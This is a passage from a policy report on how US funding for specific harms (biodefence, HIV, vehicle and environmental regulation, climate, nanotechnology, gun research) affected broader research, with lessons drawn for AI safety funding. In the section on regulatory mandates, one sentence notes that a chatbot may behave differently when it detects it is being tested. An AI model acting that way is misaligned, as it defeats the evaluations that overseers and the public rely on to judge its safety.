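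Some of the new money helped other research directly. NIAID had previously paid for work on anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds. Once biodefence funds took over those grants, it could spend the general funds on something else. NIAID also defined biodefence broadly, covering more than 50 organisms, including some that cause food poisoning and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and much of the growth in research on food-borne and water-borne infections came from biodefence funds.

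However, neither side's figures settle the dispute. NIAID's category of non-biodefence research included HIV, malaria and the immune system, so its total could rise by half while research on model microbes shrank. NIAID reported that grants on how bacteria work had increased across all committees, but that count apparently included grants funded by biodefence money. It published no separate figure for model microbes, the subject most like general-purpose research. Miller set out both sides' data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, written for *The Scientist*, and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

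NIAID's own count of research grants supports part of the complaint. The number of non-biodefence grants fell by 6%, from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, although the money for them rose by 9%. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant while its budget had almost stopped growing. But biodefence proposals were only slightly more likely to succeed than others in 2004, at 25.9% compared with 23.5%.

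Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists had joined the critics and that the director had agreed to meet the organisers. On the published evidence, the biodefence programme probably added to infectious disease research overall, but basic work on model microbes may well have lost funding.

### One pathogen or many

A second argument about biodefence was about how narrowly to spend the money. A government can pay for an anthrax vaccine, which helps in an anthrax attack and little else. It can instead look for a *broad-spectrum* drug that works against many microbes, or develop a *platform*, a method of making vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease.

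Congress favoured named threats when it paid for stockpiles. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines and vaccines that had no commercial market. Before the government could buy a product, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to declare that a particular agent posed a material threat to the United States. This gave companies a reason to work on the agents that had been declared threats. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen. The company missed a deadline, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without having received any vaccine.

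With this approach, officials know what they are buying, can test it against a defined disease and can store it before an attack. A platform cannot protect anyone until scientists have identified the new microbe and made and tested a vaccine. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs are hard to develop because viruses differ more from one another than bacteria do and have fewer parts for a drug to target.

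The main weakness of a list is that the next microbe may not be on it. In 2005, NIAID argued that work on one microbe could help with others. Its example was an experimental smallpox drug that acted on signals inside human cells and so might work against several families of viruses. In 2007, it updated its biodefence strategy to move away from making one drug for each microbe and towards broad-spectrum drugs and platforms. The Defense Department had begun its own broad-spectrum programme in 2006, with plans to spend about $1.5 billion over five years. That was a large sum for research, but it isn't directly comparable with BioShield's money, which was for purchases.

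In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, then a small company developing medicines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Moderna and NIAID began testing a COVID-19 vaccine in people about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. They could use Moderna's messenger RNA platform so quickly partly because NIAID scientists had already done narrower research on how to make vaccines against a related coronavirus, MERS.

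A product for one named disease can also help against another. The government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine, now sold as Jynneos, in case terrorists obtained the virus. In 2022 it used that vaccine against mpox, which was spreading in many countries. However, Jynneos works against mpox because the smallpox and mpox viruses are closely related, and a stockpile of it would not have helped against COVID-19.

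General methods also carry a political risk. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials who distrusted the method could stop work on several diseases at once, whereas opponents of an anthrax vaccine would have had little reason to attack influenza research. An AI safety programme that relies on one general method could face the same risk. But a government that funds only defences against named harms, such as the AI-assisted biological attacks that Britain's 2026 biosecurity spending addresses, may be unprepared for a harm nobody has named.

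### When the total grows and when it stops

HIV and biodefence each took a much larger share of a budget that was growing quickly. In both cases, other work received a smaller share but more money.

| Budget | Share for other work | Sum for other work |
|---|---|---|
| Health aid, 1992–93 to 2003–05 | about 95% to about 70% | about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion |
| NIAID, 2000 to 2005 | 98% to 61% | $1.74 billion to $2.65 billion |

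At NIAID, the share of the budget going to other work shrank by a factor of 1.6, but the total budget grew by a factor of 2.4, so funding for other work rose by about half. A falling share is almost no evidence of displacement, because when Congress adds a new programme and leaves funding for the others unchanged, their shares still fall. The same applies to general-purpose research within an AI safety budget.

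Funding for one harm may reduce other health research later, when the total budget stops growing. Suppose general research receives $60 million and a popular programme on one harm receives $40 million. If a government cuts the total by 10% but protects the popular programme, general research loses a sixth of its money. NIAID's figures show no sign of this in the first years of tight budgets. For 2006, NIAID expected biodefence to grow by 0.4% and its other research by 1.9%. But the figures end too early to show what would happen if budgets stayed tight for many years.

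HIV's prominence has not protected its funding from recent cuts. Donor governments' spending on HIV fell by a quarter, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $6.2 billion in 2025, the lowest level since 2007, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*. The United States accounted for almost all of the fall, although Congress had kept its appropriations for HIV steady. Even if HIV had been holding down other health aid, the fall would not necessarily have freed money for other diseases, because the Trump administration was cutting foreign aid generally and much of the money Congress had approved for HIV remained unspent.

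## What vehicle and environmental regulation did to broader safety work

Patients' groups asked Congress for science, but campaigners for safer cars and cleaner rivers mostly asked for rules, as families who campaign about chatbots do now. Congress responded to the car and river campaigns with a long series of laws in the 1960s and 1970s. Scholars and the agencies have since studied the laws' effects, including on research and on harms that Congress did not have in mind.

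### The 1966 vehicle safety law

Until the 1960s, American officials treated road deaths mainly as the result of bad driving. States licensed drivers, police fined careless ones, and safety campaigns urged everyone to pay attention. Critics of the carmakers, most famously Ralph Nader, argued that people would always make mistakes but engineers could limit the resulting injuries. For example, they could design a steering column to collapse in a head-on crash instead of going through the driver's chest.

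Congress accepted this argument unanimously in the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. The Act defined vehicle safety as protection against accidents that result from a vehicle's design, and against death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". Under the second half of that definition, a car could be unsafe even in a crash that was entirely the driver's fault. President Johnson signed a companion law on the same day to fund state programmes on driving and roads, so the new focus on vehicle design did not end that earlier work.

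The act let officials set performance standards for all new vehicles, which Congress hoped would force carmakers to develop safety technology. It also let officials act on defects in particular models. Congress expected little of this second power, and at first carmakers only had to notify owners of a defect, not repair it.

Congress also required the Secretary of Commerce to collect data on how vehicle design affected crashes and injuries, and to carry out whatever other research and testing the programme needed. The Secretary could buy vehicles to test and give grants to states and non-profit institutions. If the government paid for more than a minimal part of a project, the public had to have free access to the results. Congress authorised up to $51 million over three years for the programme's standards, enforcement and research, excluding work on tyres, but still had to appropriate the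 money. It authorised another $3 million to study whether the government needed its own test facility.

The research duty followed from the kind of rule Congress wanted. Each standard had to be practicable and stated in objective terms, and officials had to consider the available research before setting it. They could hardly write such standards without knowing how cars and bodies behave in a crash.

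### From standards to recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which took over this work in 1970, began much as Congress had intended, issuing standards for brakes, seat belts, fuel tanks and dozens of other features. But by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped forcing new technology on carmakers and was mostly overseeing recalls. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, and David Harfst, a lawyer, described this change in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) and again in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). By their figures, carmakers recalled about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 and over 39 million in 1976–80.

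A standard applies to every new vehicle and can protect people from drivers' mistakes, while a recall repairs a fault in certain models. In a crash survey NHTSA published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%, and some of those vehicles were old or badly maintained. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that nobody knew whether the safety benefits of recalls justified their costs. One econometric study estimates that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%, so recalls probably do some good, but they don't address the far more common crashes in which the car worked as designed.

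### Why the agency changed course

Mashaw and Harfst blame what they call legal culture. They argue that American judges and politicians are suspicious of officials who order companies to do something new but comfortable with punishing companies for something that has already gone wrong.

Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it. Judges wanted real-world evidence that compliance was feasible, but such evidence barely existed for technology that few cars yet had. Courts decided ten cases about NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and NHTSA lost six. In the most damaging loss, in 1972, Chrysler challenged a standard for *passive restraints*, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. The court rejected most of Chrysler's objections but sent the standard back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely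 enough. In recall cases, by contrast, NHTSA only had to show that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain the failures or prove that anyone had been hurt.

The Chrysler ruling left in place the ignition interlock, a device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it, although supporters estimated that it could save 10,000 lives a year. The same law required carmakers to repair defects for free and strengthened NHTSA's powers to investigate them. White House officials were also starting to demand cost-benefit analysis of standards, but not of recalls.

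President Reagan's appointees then slowed rulemaking further, often by asking for more research. One NHTSA engineer described a proposal for hooks in the rear seats of cars, estimated to cost a dollar per car. The agency's head never rejected it, but kept sending it back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. Framing AI safety as a research problem carries the same risk of delay.

Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that much of this account does not fit the data. NHTSA issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than before its court defeats of 1972. Its proposals for new rules fell sharply only after Congress turned against the interlock in 1974. The recall totals also included many that carmakers had started themselves, and NHTSA initiated fewer defect recalls just after 1972.

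Coglianese preferred three other explanations: a new agency naturally writes many of its rules early, public support had weakened, and NHTSA's budget for operations and research had been shrinking since 1972. He added that safety standards cost an average of $268 per car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, after adjusting for inflation. An agency that had given up on rules would be unlikely to impose such a large increase.

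Mashaw and Harfst replied that about 98% of the cost for 2001 models came from standards already in effect for 1974 models or from later improvements to two of those standards. The two sides disagree less on this point than it seems, since NHTSA kept regulating but mostly by extending its early work.

Coglianese has the better evidence that the 1972 defeats were not the only cause, and the revolt against the interlock fits the timing better. Mashaw and Harfst can account for that revolt because they count Congress and the White House as part of legal culture, but this makes their explanation so broad that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. Senators also favoured recalls before courts made them easy. In May 1973 the Senate Committee on Commerce approved a bill to require free repairs, but NHTSA did not win its main recall cases until 1975 to 1977.

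### How far the original frame was responsible

In 1966, Congress described cars as unsafe products and chose general standards as the main remedy. That description also covered defects, so when standards met resistance, NHTSA could turn to recalls without asking for a new mission. The product-regulation frame allowed this shift but did not cause it by itself. A recall also has a clear culprit, unlike a general standard. Supporters of a broad AI product law should therefore expect pressure to enforce it in response to individual scandals.

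*The Road to Transportation Justice* (2022), an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, puts more of the blame for NHTSA's failures on framing, specifically an idea of consumer protection that centres on the person who buys the car. A large sport utility vehicle may protect its buyer well and still be more dangerous to pedestrians. This is a fair criticism of what the agency did, but the 1966 act did not require such a narrow focus, since it defined safety as protection for "the public".

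The frame also left out much of what made safety equipment work. NHTSA estimates that seat belts accounted for about 60% of the lives its standards saved from 1983 to 2002, mainly because more people wore them. Carmakers had installed belts long before, but many drivers ignored them, and the largest gains came after states passed laws requiring people to wear them.

### Research money and crash data

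NHTSA's operating budget shrank as product regulation retreated, from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988. Consumer prices rose by more than 60% in those years, so the agency lost about half its purchasing power. Nearly a third of its professional staff left. These cuts came when research might have been expected to gain, if regulation had been drawing money away from it.

The agency's researchers did gain some freedom, because Reagan's appointees planned no new rules and let them study whatever interested them. The budget figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how research fared on its own. But they suggest that rulemaking and research depended on the same political support and lost it together, rather than one displacing the other.

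NHTSA's crash-data systems lasted. Since 1975 the agency has recorded every fatal crash on American public roads, and it has also investigated a sample of less serious ones. *NHTSA RD&T Funding*, a table from RITA, the transport department's research office, shows three annual budgets from the 2000s. Between the first and the last, funding for research on how vehicles and human bodies withstand crashes fell from $25.3 million to $19.2 million, while funding for data rose from $32.6 million to $33.9 million. In the last budget, more than half of the research and analysis money went to data. The record of fatal crashes cost only about $7 million a year.

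Good records can also help researchers answer questions that embarrass the regulator. In 2004 NHTSA estimated that if carmakers had added no safety technology since 1960, vehicle occupant deaths per 100 million miles driven would still have fallen from 4.61 in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25, so by that estimate nearly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened without the added technology. The estimate would not have been credible without decades of crash data.

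These programmes remain vulnerable to cuts. NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) still listed crash data and vehicle safety research separately. In July 2025, however, Consumer Reports (2025) joined other groups in opposing a House bill that would have cut more than $10 million from the agency's operations and research account. The bill would also have removed nearly $78 million in supplementary funds, and the groups warned that this loss would harm crash-data collection and research.

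### A separate law for each kind of pollution

Environmental regulation grew one problem at a time. After the government set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, Congress passed major laws on air that year, on water in 1972, and on waste and toxic chemicals in 1976. Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up buried chemical waste and similar sites in 1980, after families at Love Canal in New York learned their homes stood beside such waste.

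The EPA organised itself around these laws. Each office carried out its own law and had little reason to ask whether another office was dealing with something worse. The same pollutant could fall under several laws with different goals. For example, a factory might trap a poison in a filter to keep it out of the air, and then have to bury the filter.

EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), written by expert advisers to the agency, credited the laws with real benefits but called the EPA a "reactive" agency. The public told Congress about a problem, Congress passed a law, and the EPA spent the money that came with it. The agency made very little effort to anticipate problems nobody had complained about.

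### Comparing risks with budgets

In 1986 the EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, had about 75 senior managers and staff compare 31 environmental problems. The resulting report, EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health risks, damage to nature, and "welfare effects," such as acid rain's damage to statues. The rankings covered only *residual* risk, meaning the risk that remained after companies complied with existing controls.

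The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk* quotes EPA staff as concluding that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also noted that waste sites received far more attention and money than indoor air pollution or pesticides, which the staff considered more dangerous. *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16*, a campaign newsletter from the Environmental Research Foundation, listed the levels of public concern that the EPA had reported from opinion polls.

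| Problem | EPA staff's view of the remaining risk | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | relatively low | high |
| Pesticides | relatively high | medium |
| Indoor air pollution | relatively high | low |
| Global warming | relatively high | low |

This supports the idea that legislatures fund what the public worries about, but people may also have feared waste sites partly because Congress and the EPA kept talking about them. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed the difficulty of setting priorities on the detailed instructions in the laws, but also on public pressure, the agency's bureaucracy and poor data.

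The mismatch does not show that waste programmes took money from indoor air. Congress financed most of Superfund through special taxes, largely on oil and chemicals, and it probably would not have imposed them to study the air in people's homes. Without Superfund, much of that money might never have reached the EPA.

A low remaining risk can also mean that a programme is working. Suppose waste sites would kill 100 people a year, but a $500 million programme cuts this to 10. Indoor air kills 60, and the government spends $5 million on it. Cancelling the waste programme would cause 90 more deaths a year. A comparison of remaining risks leaves out those deaths, so indoor air looks six times as serious and the budget looks absurd. It would be better to compare how many lives an extra $1 million could save in each area.

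In 1989 the EPA's new administrator, William Reilly, asked its outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the staff's work. The board formed a committee of 39 experts from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. The committee put climate change and habitat destruction among the most serious ecological risks, and indoor pollution among the most serious health risks. It advised the EPA to aim for "the greatest risk reduction", which avoids some of the trouble with ranking by remaining risk. It also advised the EPA to use whatever discretion it had over its budget to follow those priorities.

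That discretion was limited because, as GAO pointed out, the EPA worked under about a dozen separate laws and had little freedom to move money between them. When Reilly released the committee's report in a speech titled *Aiming Before We Shoot*, he asked for a national debate on environmental priorities. He needed one because only Congress could make most of the changes.

### Whose judgement of risk

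Critics replied that the public judged risk by different criteria from experts, not just less accurately. The psychologist Paul Slovic had found that experts tend to judge a hazard by expected deaths, while other people also consider whether they chose it, whether they dread it and whether it could cause a catastrophe. For example, people can test their house for radon or open a window, but they cannot move a chemical dump that a company left next door. The law professor Donald Hornstein objected that comparing total harm ignores who bears it, and poor neighbourhoods often have more than their share of waste sites.

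The experts conceded part of this in *Reducing Risk*, where they acknowledged that setting priorities would always involve "subjective judgments and uncertainty". Their second recommendation was to give damage to nature as much importance as damage to human health, a judgment that many people would share but no measurement could establish. Political opponents who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test also cited *Unfinished Business* in support.

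The critics are right that a ranking cannot determine what a government should value, but it can correct factual errors, such as the belief that the air in a house is harmless.

### What a mandate gives research, and what it narrows

Regulators can produce useful tools when they need evidence that will hold up in court. After losing to Chrysler in court, NHTSA took about nine months to specify the test dummy better and reissue its standard. Engineers could use an agreed dummy to compare any belt or airbag, whatever happened to that rule. An agreed test for chatbots and self-harm would be harder to write, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

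A mandate also gives research a regular place in the budget, but usually ties it to the regulator's job. The current version of the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* requires research on "any area or aspect" of vehicle safety that officials need to carry out the law. That gives broad support to research on neck injuries, but little to work on reducing cities' need for cars. On its 2016 web page *Research & Data*, NHTSA said it chose research projects by how many crashes and injuries they might prevent, and aligned them with what Congress had ordered.

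Legislators can widen an agency's mandate through a law about something else. When Congress renewed Superfund in 1986, it added a university research programme on hazardous substances. It also told the EPA to study radon and other indoor air pollution, without giving it power to regulate them. Political support for cleaning up waste sites thus helped fund research on indoor air pollution, one of the problems that EPA staff would soon rank above waste sites.

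## Research programmes on climate, nanotechnology and gun violence

Car and pollution laws gave regulators money for research because their rules needed evidence. On climate change, nanotechnology and gun violence, American officials put research ahead of regulation. An advocate who describes AI safety as an unsolved scientific problem is asking officials to treat AI in a similar way.

### Climate research and the postponement of decisions

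The US Global Change Research Program began in 1989 as an initiative of President George H. W. Bush, and Congress unanimously wrote it into law in the Global Change Research Act of 1990. It coordinates many agencies' work on climate and other changes to the Earth, and each agency receives its own appropriation.

The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. wrote his doctoral thesis on the act and later a two-part history, *Policy history of the US Global Change Research Program* (2000). In The Honest Broker's *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025), he writes that scientists supported the act because they expected more funding, Democrats because they hoped the findings would push the government to act on climate change, and Republicans because they saw research as a substitute for other action.

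*Wanted* (2003), by Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz in Issues in Science and Technology, put spending over the US climate research programme's first 13 years at more than $20 billion, or about $1.5 billion a year. Half went to equipment for observing the Earth from space. Pielke and Sarewitz argued that research itself "served as action" for politicians, who had found that they could survive a fierce dispute by promising that science would settle it later.

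Congress had asked in the act for something more practical, "usable information on which to base policy decisions" (text published by the National Agricultural Law Center). Pielke (1995), in *Usable information for policy*, found that the White House committee in charge had fallen short of this, and the government replaced the committee in 1994 partly for that reason. The programme continued to emphasise physical science. In 2000 it planned to spend about $1.7 billion, of which only $92 million, or 5%, was for research on the human side of global change.

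Pielke's explanation is that scientists and science administrators designed the programme to predict how the Earth would behave. According to his history, whose conclusions he quotes in *Original Sin*, they assumed that policy would follow once research supplied the answers. They did not explicitly link the programme to what policymakers needed to know.

#### Objections to Pielke's account

Pielke and Sarewitz are more persuasive about why politicians liked the programme than about its effect on policy. Research could have delayed decisions only if Congress would otherwise have acted sooner, and Congress had other reasons not to act. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. Better temperature forecasts would not have resolved either objection. If the government had spent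 less on science, opponents of regulation could still have pointed to scientific uncertainty, perhaps more convincingly.

The programme's findings eventually helped people who wanted action. In 2009 the EPA relied heavily on the programme's assessments when it concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health, a finding it needed before it could regulate them. In a review of the programme's first 25 years, the National Academies also credited its reports with informing decision-makers at all levels. Pielke and Sarewitz themselves acknowledged major scientific advances.

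The $20 billion is also a poor measure of how much funding the research frame secured, because the programme combined the budgets of existing agencies, which would presumably have launched some of the satellites anyway. Pielke and Sarewitz wanted more research on cleaner energy and on reducing the damage from extreme weather, and they complained that public and private energy research had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1970s. But federal energy research had already dropped steeply in the early 1980s, so the decline is weak evidence that climate science displaced energy research.

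#### When it makes sense to wait

Waiting for research is sometimes sensible. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and a rule that costs $10 billion upfront would prevent $40 billion of harm if it is. Adopting the rule now is worth $10 billion on average (half of 40, minus 10). A $1 billion study would show whether the danger is real, so the government could avoid paying for a useless rule. If a tenth of the harm happens before the study ends, waiting is worth $12 billion on average, slightly more than acting now. If half of the harm happens first, waiting is worth only $4 billion.

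This calculation assumes that the study ends and that somebody then makes a decision. In the 1990 act, Congress required a scientific assessment at least every four years but did not commit itself to acting on the results. The Honest Broker counts only five national assessments in 35 years, along with a series of reports under George W. Bush.

AI safety research has the same broad appeal as climate research did in 1990. A company that opposes regulation can support the research, and so can a campaigner who expects the results to justify strict rules. The risk is that legislators will fund it and consider the matter dealt with.

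However, much of the research that AI safety advocates want differs from climate prediction. Pielke and Sarewitz thought policymakers needed research that gave them more choices in the present. Methods for controlling advanced models would give them more choices, because a regulator cannot require a safeguard that nobody has invented. Forecasts of when models will become dangerous are more like climate projections, and politicians could argue about them for decades. Advocates could also ask for a law that sets a date for a decision, even if the science is still unsettled.

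Describing a problem as scientific did not protect the climate programme from politics either. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract of the consultancy coordinating the next national assessment, and later that month it dismissed the assessment's authors. Before those dismissals, Pielke pointed out that Congress had still appropriated billions of dollars for the programme's research and that an assessment was cheap to produce.

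### Nanotechnology and the safety share

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in fiscal 2001, coordinates federal work on materials and devices at a scale of 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Its aims, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), were economic benefits, a better quality of life and national security. The initiative's first plan anticipated materials ten times stronger than steel and much lighter, and methods of finding tumours only a few cells in size. One industry analyst expected worldwide sales of products containing nanotechnology to grow from $50 billion in 2006 to $2.6 trillion by 2014.

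The properties that make nanomaterials useful may also make them harmful. Some particles are small enough to enter cells and perhaps to pass from the blood into the brain. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, told a House committee that a particle's shape matters as well as its chemistry. He gave the example of a skillet and a knife, which are both mostly iron but injure people in different ways. Rules based only on a material's chemical composition could therefore miss the danger.

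The US National Nanotechnology Initiative divided its research into seven areas. Six were about discovering and developing the technology, and the seventh covered its effects on society, including safety. For fiscal 2006 the initiative reported $37.7 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks, or 3% of a total of $1.3 billion.

#### What counted as safety research

Some senators doubted that the risks of nanotechnology were getting enough attention. In a letter described in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*, they said they were "extremely concerned" and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out where the money was going.

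GAO examined the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research and judged that 22 of them, worth $6.5 million, were mainly about something else. Many aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up polluted soil and water or to detect hazards such as toxic gases. These projects might well have protected people, but they would not have shown whether the nanoparticles themselves were dangerous.

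GAO attributed the overcounting to a change in categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for environmental improvement. After it adopted new categories, agencies listed existing projects under safety because they could find nowhere better to put them. GAO also found that the count left out some safety research. The Food and Drug Administration had paid for 15 safety projects out of its operating funds, which the initiative did not count, and medical researchers were learning how toxic some particles were while they developed new ways to deliver drugs.

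Maynard used a stricter test, counting only research highly relevant to risk. He estimated that the United States had spent $13 million on it in 2006, compared with $24 million in Europe. He complained that the initiative claimed five times as much in its 2008 safety strategy. The initiative had counted a longer list of projects, which included scientific instruments and medical applications.

| Count of safety research in fiscal 2006 | Amount | Share of all nanotechnology research |
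|---|---|---|
| The initiative's 2008 strategy, on Maynard's account | about $65 million | 5% |
| The initiative's budget report | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| GAO, after removing the 22 projects | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Maynard | $13 million | 1% |

The largest count is five times the smallest, although all the counts cover the same year. If an advocate persuaded Congress to double "safety research", the whole increase could come from changing the definition of the term.

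#### Who was in charge

In its 2009 *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, a National Research Council committee criticised the 2008 strategy for lacking clear goals, a plan for reaching them and an estimate of the money needed. Most of the 2006 projects listed in the strategy dealt with basic nanoscience or new applications and had no explicit connection with risk. The committee was surprised to read that agencies should not sacrifice fundamental research to fill gaps in the research regulators needed. It also found that nobody would be accountable if the strategy failed. It was less critical of the initiative's choice of topics, and said that the five research categories "address research that is important", as quoted by AIP, which reports on science policy.

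The initiative's staff objected strongly in the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009). They said the committee had judged a general strategy as if it were a detailed plan. They listed public meetings and consultations to rebut the charge that agencies had written the strategy "in a federal vacuum". They also argued that toxicity tests on new medicines do produce knowledge about risk, and that they had counted only the part of each medical project's budget that paid for such work.

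They had the better case on consultation and a reasonable one on medical research, but they were less convincing about responsibility. They said the president's science adviser was ultimately accountable, but also that each agency set its own milestones and followed its own appropriations. GAO had found that the initiative had no money and could not tell agencies what to study.

Agencies' missions therefore strongly affected how much of their nanotechnology research addressed risk. The institute that studies workplace safety devoted all of its nanotechnology research to risk, and the EPA devoted 82%. The National Science Foundation devoted only 6%, but its budget was so large that it still supplied nearly half of the safety funding after GAO's corrections. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, devoted 3%.

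#### Whether safety research lost money

GAO (2012) reported that safety research grew from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, when it made up about 5% of total nanotechnology research funding. This small share does not show that the promise of economic growth took money away from safety. Without the initiative, Congress might have spent almost nothing on the risks of nanotechnology, since there had been no well-known disaster. The nanotechnology case is fairly encouraging for people who want to fund general AI safety research, because much of the work studied how the properties of particles affect living things in general, rather than responding to injuries from one product.

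The labelling remained unreliable, though. In the same report, GAO could not tell whether 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed were mainly about risk. Maynard had asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget for safety, including $50 million a year for the most urgent questions, but Congress never enacted such a minimum. Because the definitions were so loose, agencies could have met part of a 10% quota by reclassifying existing projects as safety research.

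Governments similarly fund AI mainly for economic growth or national power, with safety as one component. The phrase "AI safety" is at least as easy to stretch. An agency could apply it to AI software that forecasts floods or catches online fraud, which makes people safer but teaches scientists little about controlling AI. If agencies had to publish a short description of every project, outsiders could check the totals, as GAO and Maynard did.

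AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, whereas a manufacturer can sell a stronger nanomaterial without knowing whether its dust is toxic. Some AI safety research may therefore take place even within a programme meant to promote the technology, which will make it harder to say how much of the programme is safety research.

### Gun research and the Dickey Amendment

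In the public-health approach to gun violence, researchers treat a shooting as an injury whose causes they can study, much as engineers study car crashes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, began studying violence this way in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s it was spending about $2.6 million a year on gun-injury research.

One study it funded became especially controversial. Kellermann and colleagues (1993), in *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home*, compared the households of 388 people killed at home with similar households nearby. After adjusting for differences such as illegal drug use and previous violence, they found that the odds of homicide were about 2.7 times as high in homes with a gun. Critics replied that people may buy guns because they are already in danger, so the guns may not be the cause of the higher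 risk.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, accused the CDC of using science to campaign for gun control, and its allies in Congress tried to abolish the agency's injury centre. Some officials had made the accusation easier to believe. Mark Rosenberg, who led the centre, told the Washington Post in 1994 that he wanted Americans to see guns the way they had come to see cigarettes, as dirty, deadly and banned.

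#### The 1996 amendment

The attempt to abolish the centre failed, but in 1996 the House voted to take $2.6 million out of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research. Congress later restored the money but directed it to research on brain injuries. It also adopted the Dickey Amendment, named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. The amendment barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control".

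The amendment's wording bans advocacy but permits research. Officials still chose to avoid the subject, because they had just lost the entire research budget and could not be sure which findings a hostile committee would call advocacy. According to a group of mayors who favoured gun control, CDC funding for research on gun injuries fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012, to about $100,000. Congress applied the same restriction to NIH in its appropriations for 2012, after gun-rights supporters objected to a study NIH had funded.

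Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, used the relationship between deaths and federal research funding for other leading causes of death to predict funding for gun violence research. They predicted about $1.4 billion for 2004 to 2015 but found only $22 million, or 1.6% of that. The gap is a rough guide to what may have been lost, since funding depends on scientific opportunity as well as deaths. It also can't isolate the amendment's effect, because gun research had received little money before 1996.

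#### What changed in 2020

President Obama ordered the CDC to resume gun research in 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. He asked Congress for $10 million, but Congress did not provide it. In 2018, after another school shooting, Congress clarified in report language that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but again gave it no money for the research.

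In December 2019, Congress appropriated $25 million for gun violence research in fiscal 2020, split equally between the CDC and NIH. The House had wanted twice as much. Researchers regained their funding even though Congress kept the Dickey Amendment in force. The sum was small, at about $630 for each of the nearly 40,000 gun deaths in 2019. Congress was still providing $25 million in 2024, by which time inflation had reduced its value by about a sixth.

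Dickey had changed his mind. In 2012 he and Rosenberg, by then his friend, wrote in the Washington Post that the government should fund research on preventing gun injuries. They contrasted the near absence of such research with the roughly $240 million a year the country spent on traffic safety research.

#### What provoked the ban

The contrast with traffic research suggests that a public-health frame isn't enough to provoke a ban. Researchers at the vehicle safety agency worked openly in support of regulation, and carmakers fought its standards in court, but Congress never told the agency to stop studying crashes. Gun researchers faced an organised movement of owners who thought the findings would be used against them. That movement was especially alert in 1996, because Congress had introduced background checks for gun buyers in 1993 and banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994.

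The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, described gun violence as a crime problem and continued to fund studies of guns after 1996, including work on a Boston project to reduce shootings by young gang members. This framing let some research continue when opponents had singled out the CDC, but it did not guarantee funding, and the institute's gun research dwindled in the following decade.

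AI safety research shares several features that made gun research vulnerable. Its public budget is small and mostly held by a few agencies, so a legislature could remove it without hurting many voters. Many researchers have strong views on regulation, and their opponents can quote them. Under a vague ban on using public money to "promote AI regulation", officials could also avoid work that the ban did not prohibit, such as tests of whether models deceive people, for fear of breaking it.

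AI has no equivalent of the NRA, whose millions of members want to protect something they own. AI companies do their own safety research and often ask governments for more of it, although they might object to a study that could expose them to lawsuits. The CDC's experience suggests that supporters of AI research could leave campaigns for particular rules to people outside the agencies that fund the science. They could also describe the work in terms that its likely opponents accept. Officials already seem to do this, judging by the renaming of the British and American AI institutes.

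## Which AI problems legislatures have chosen to act on

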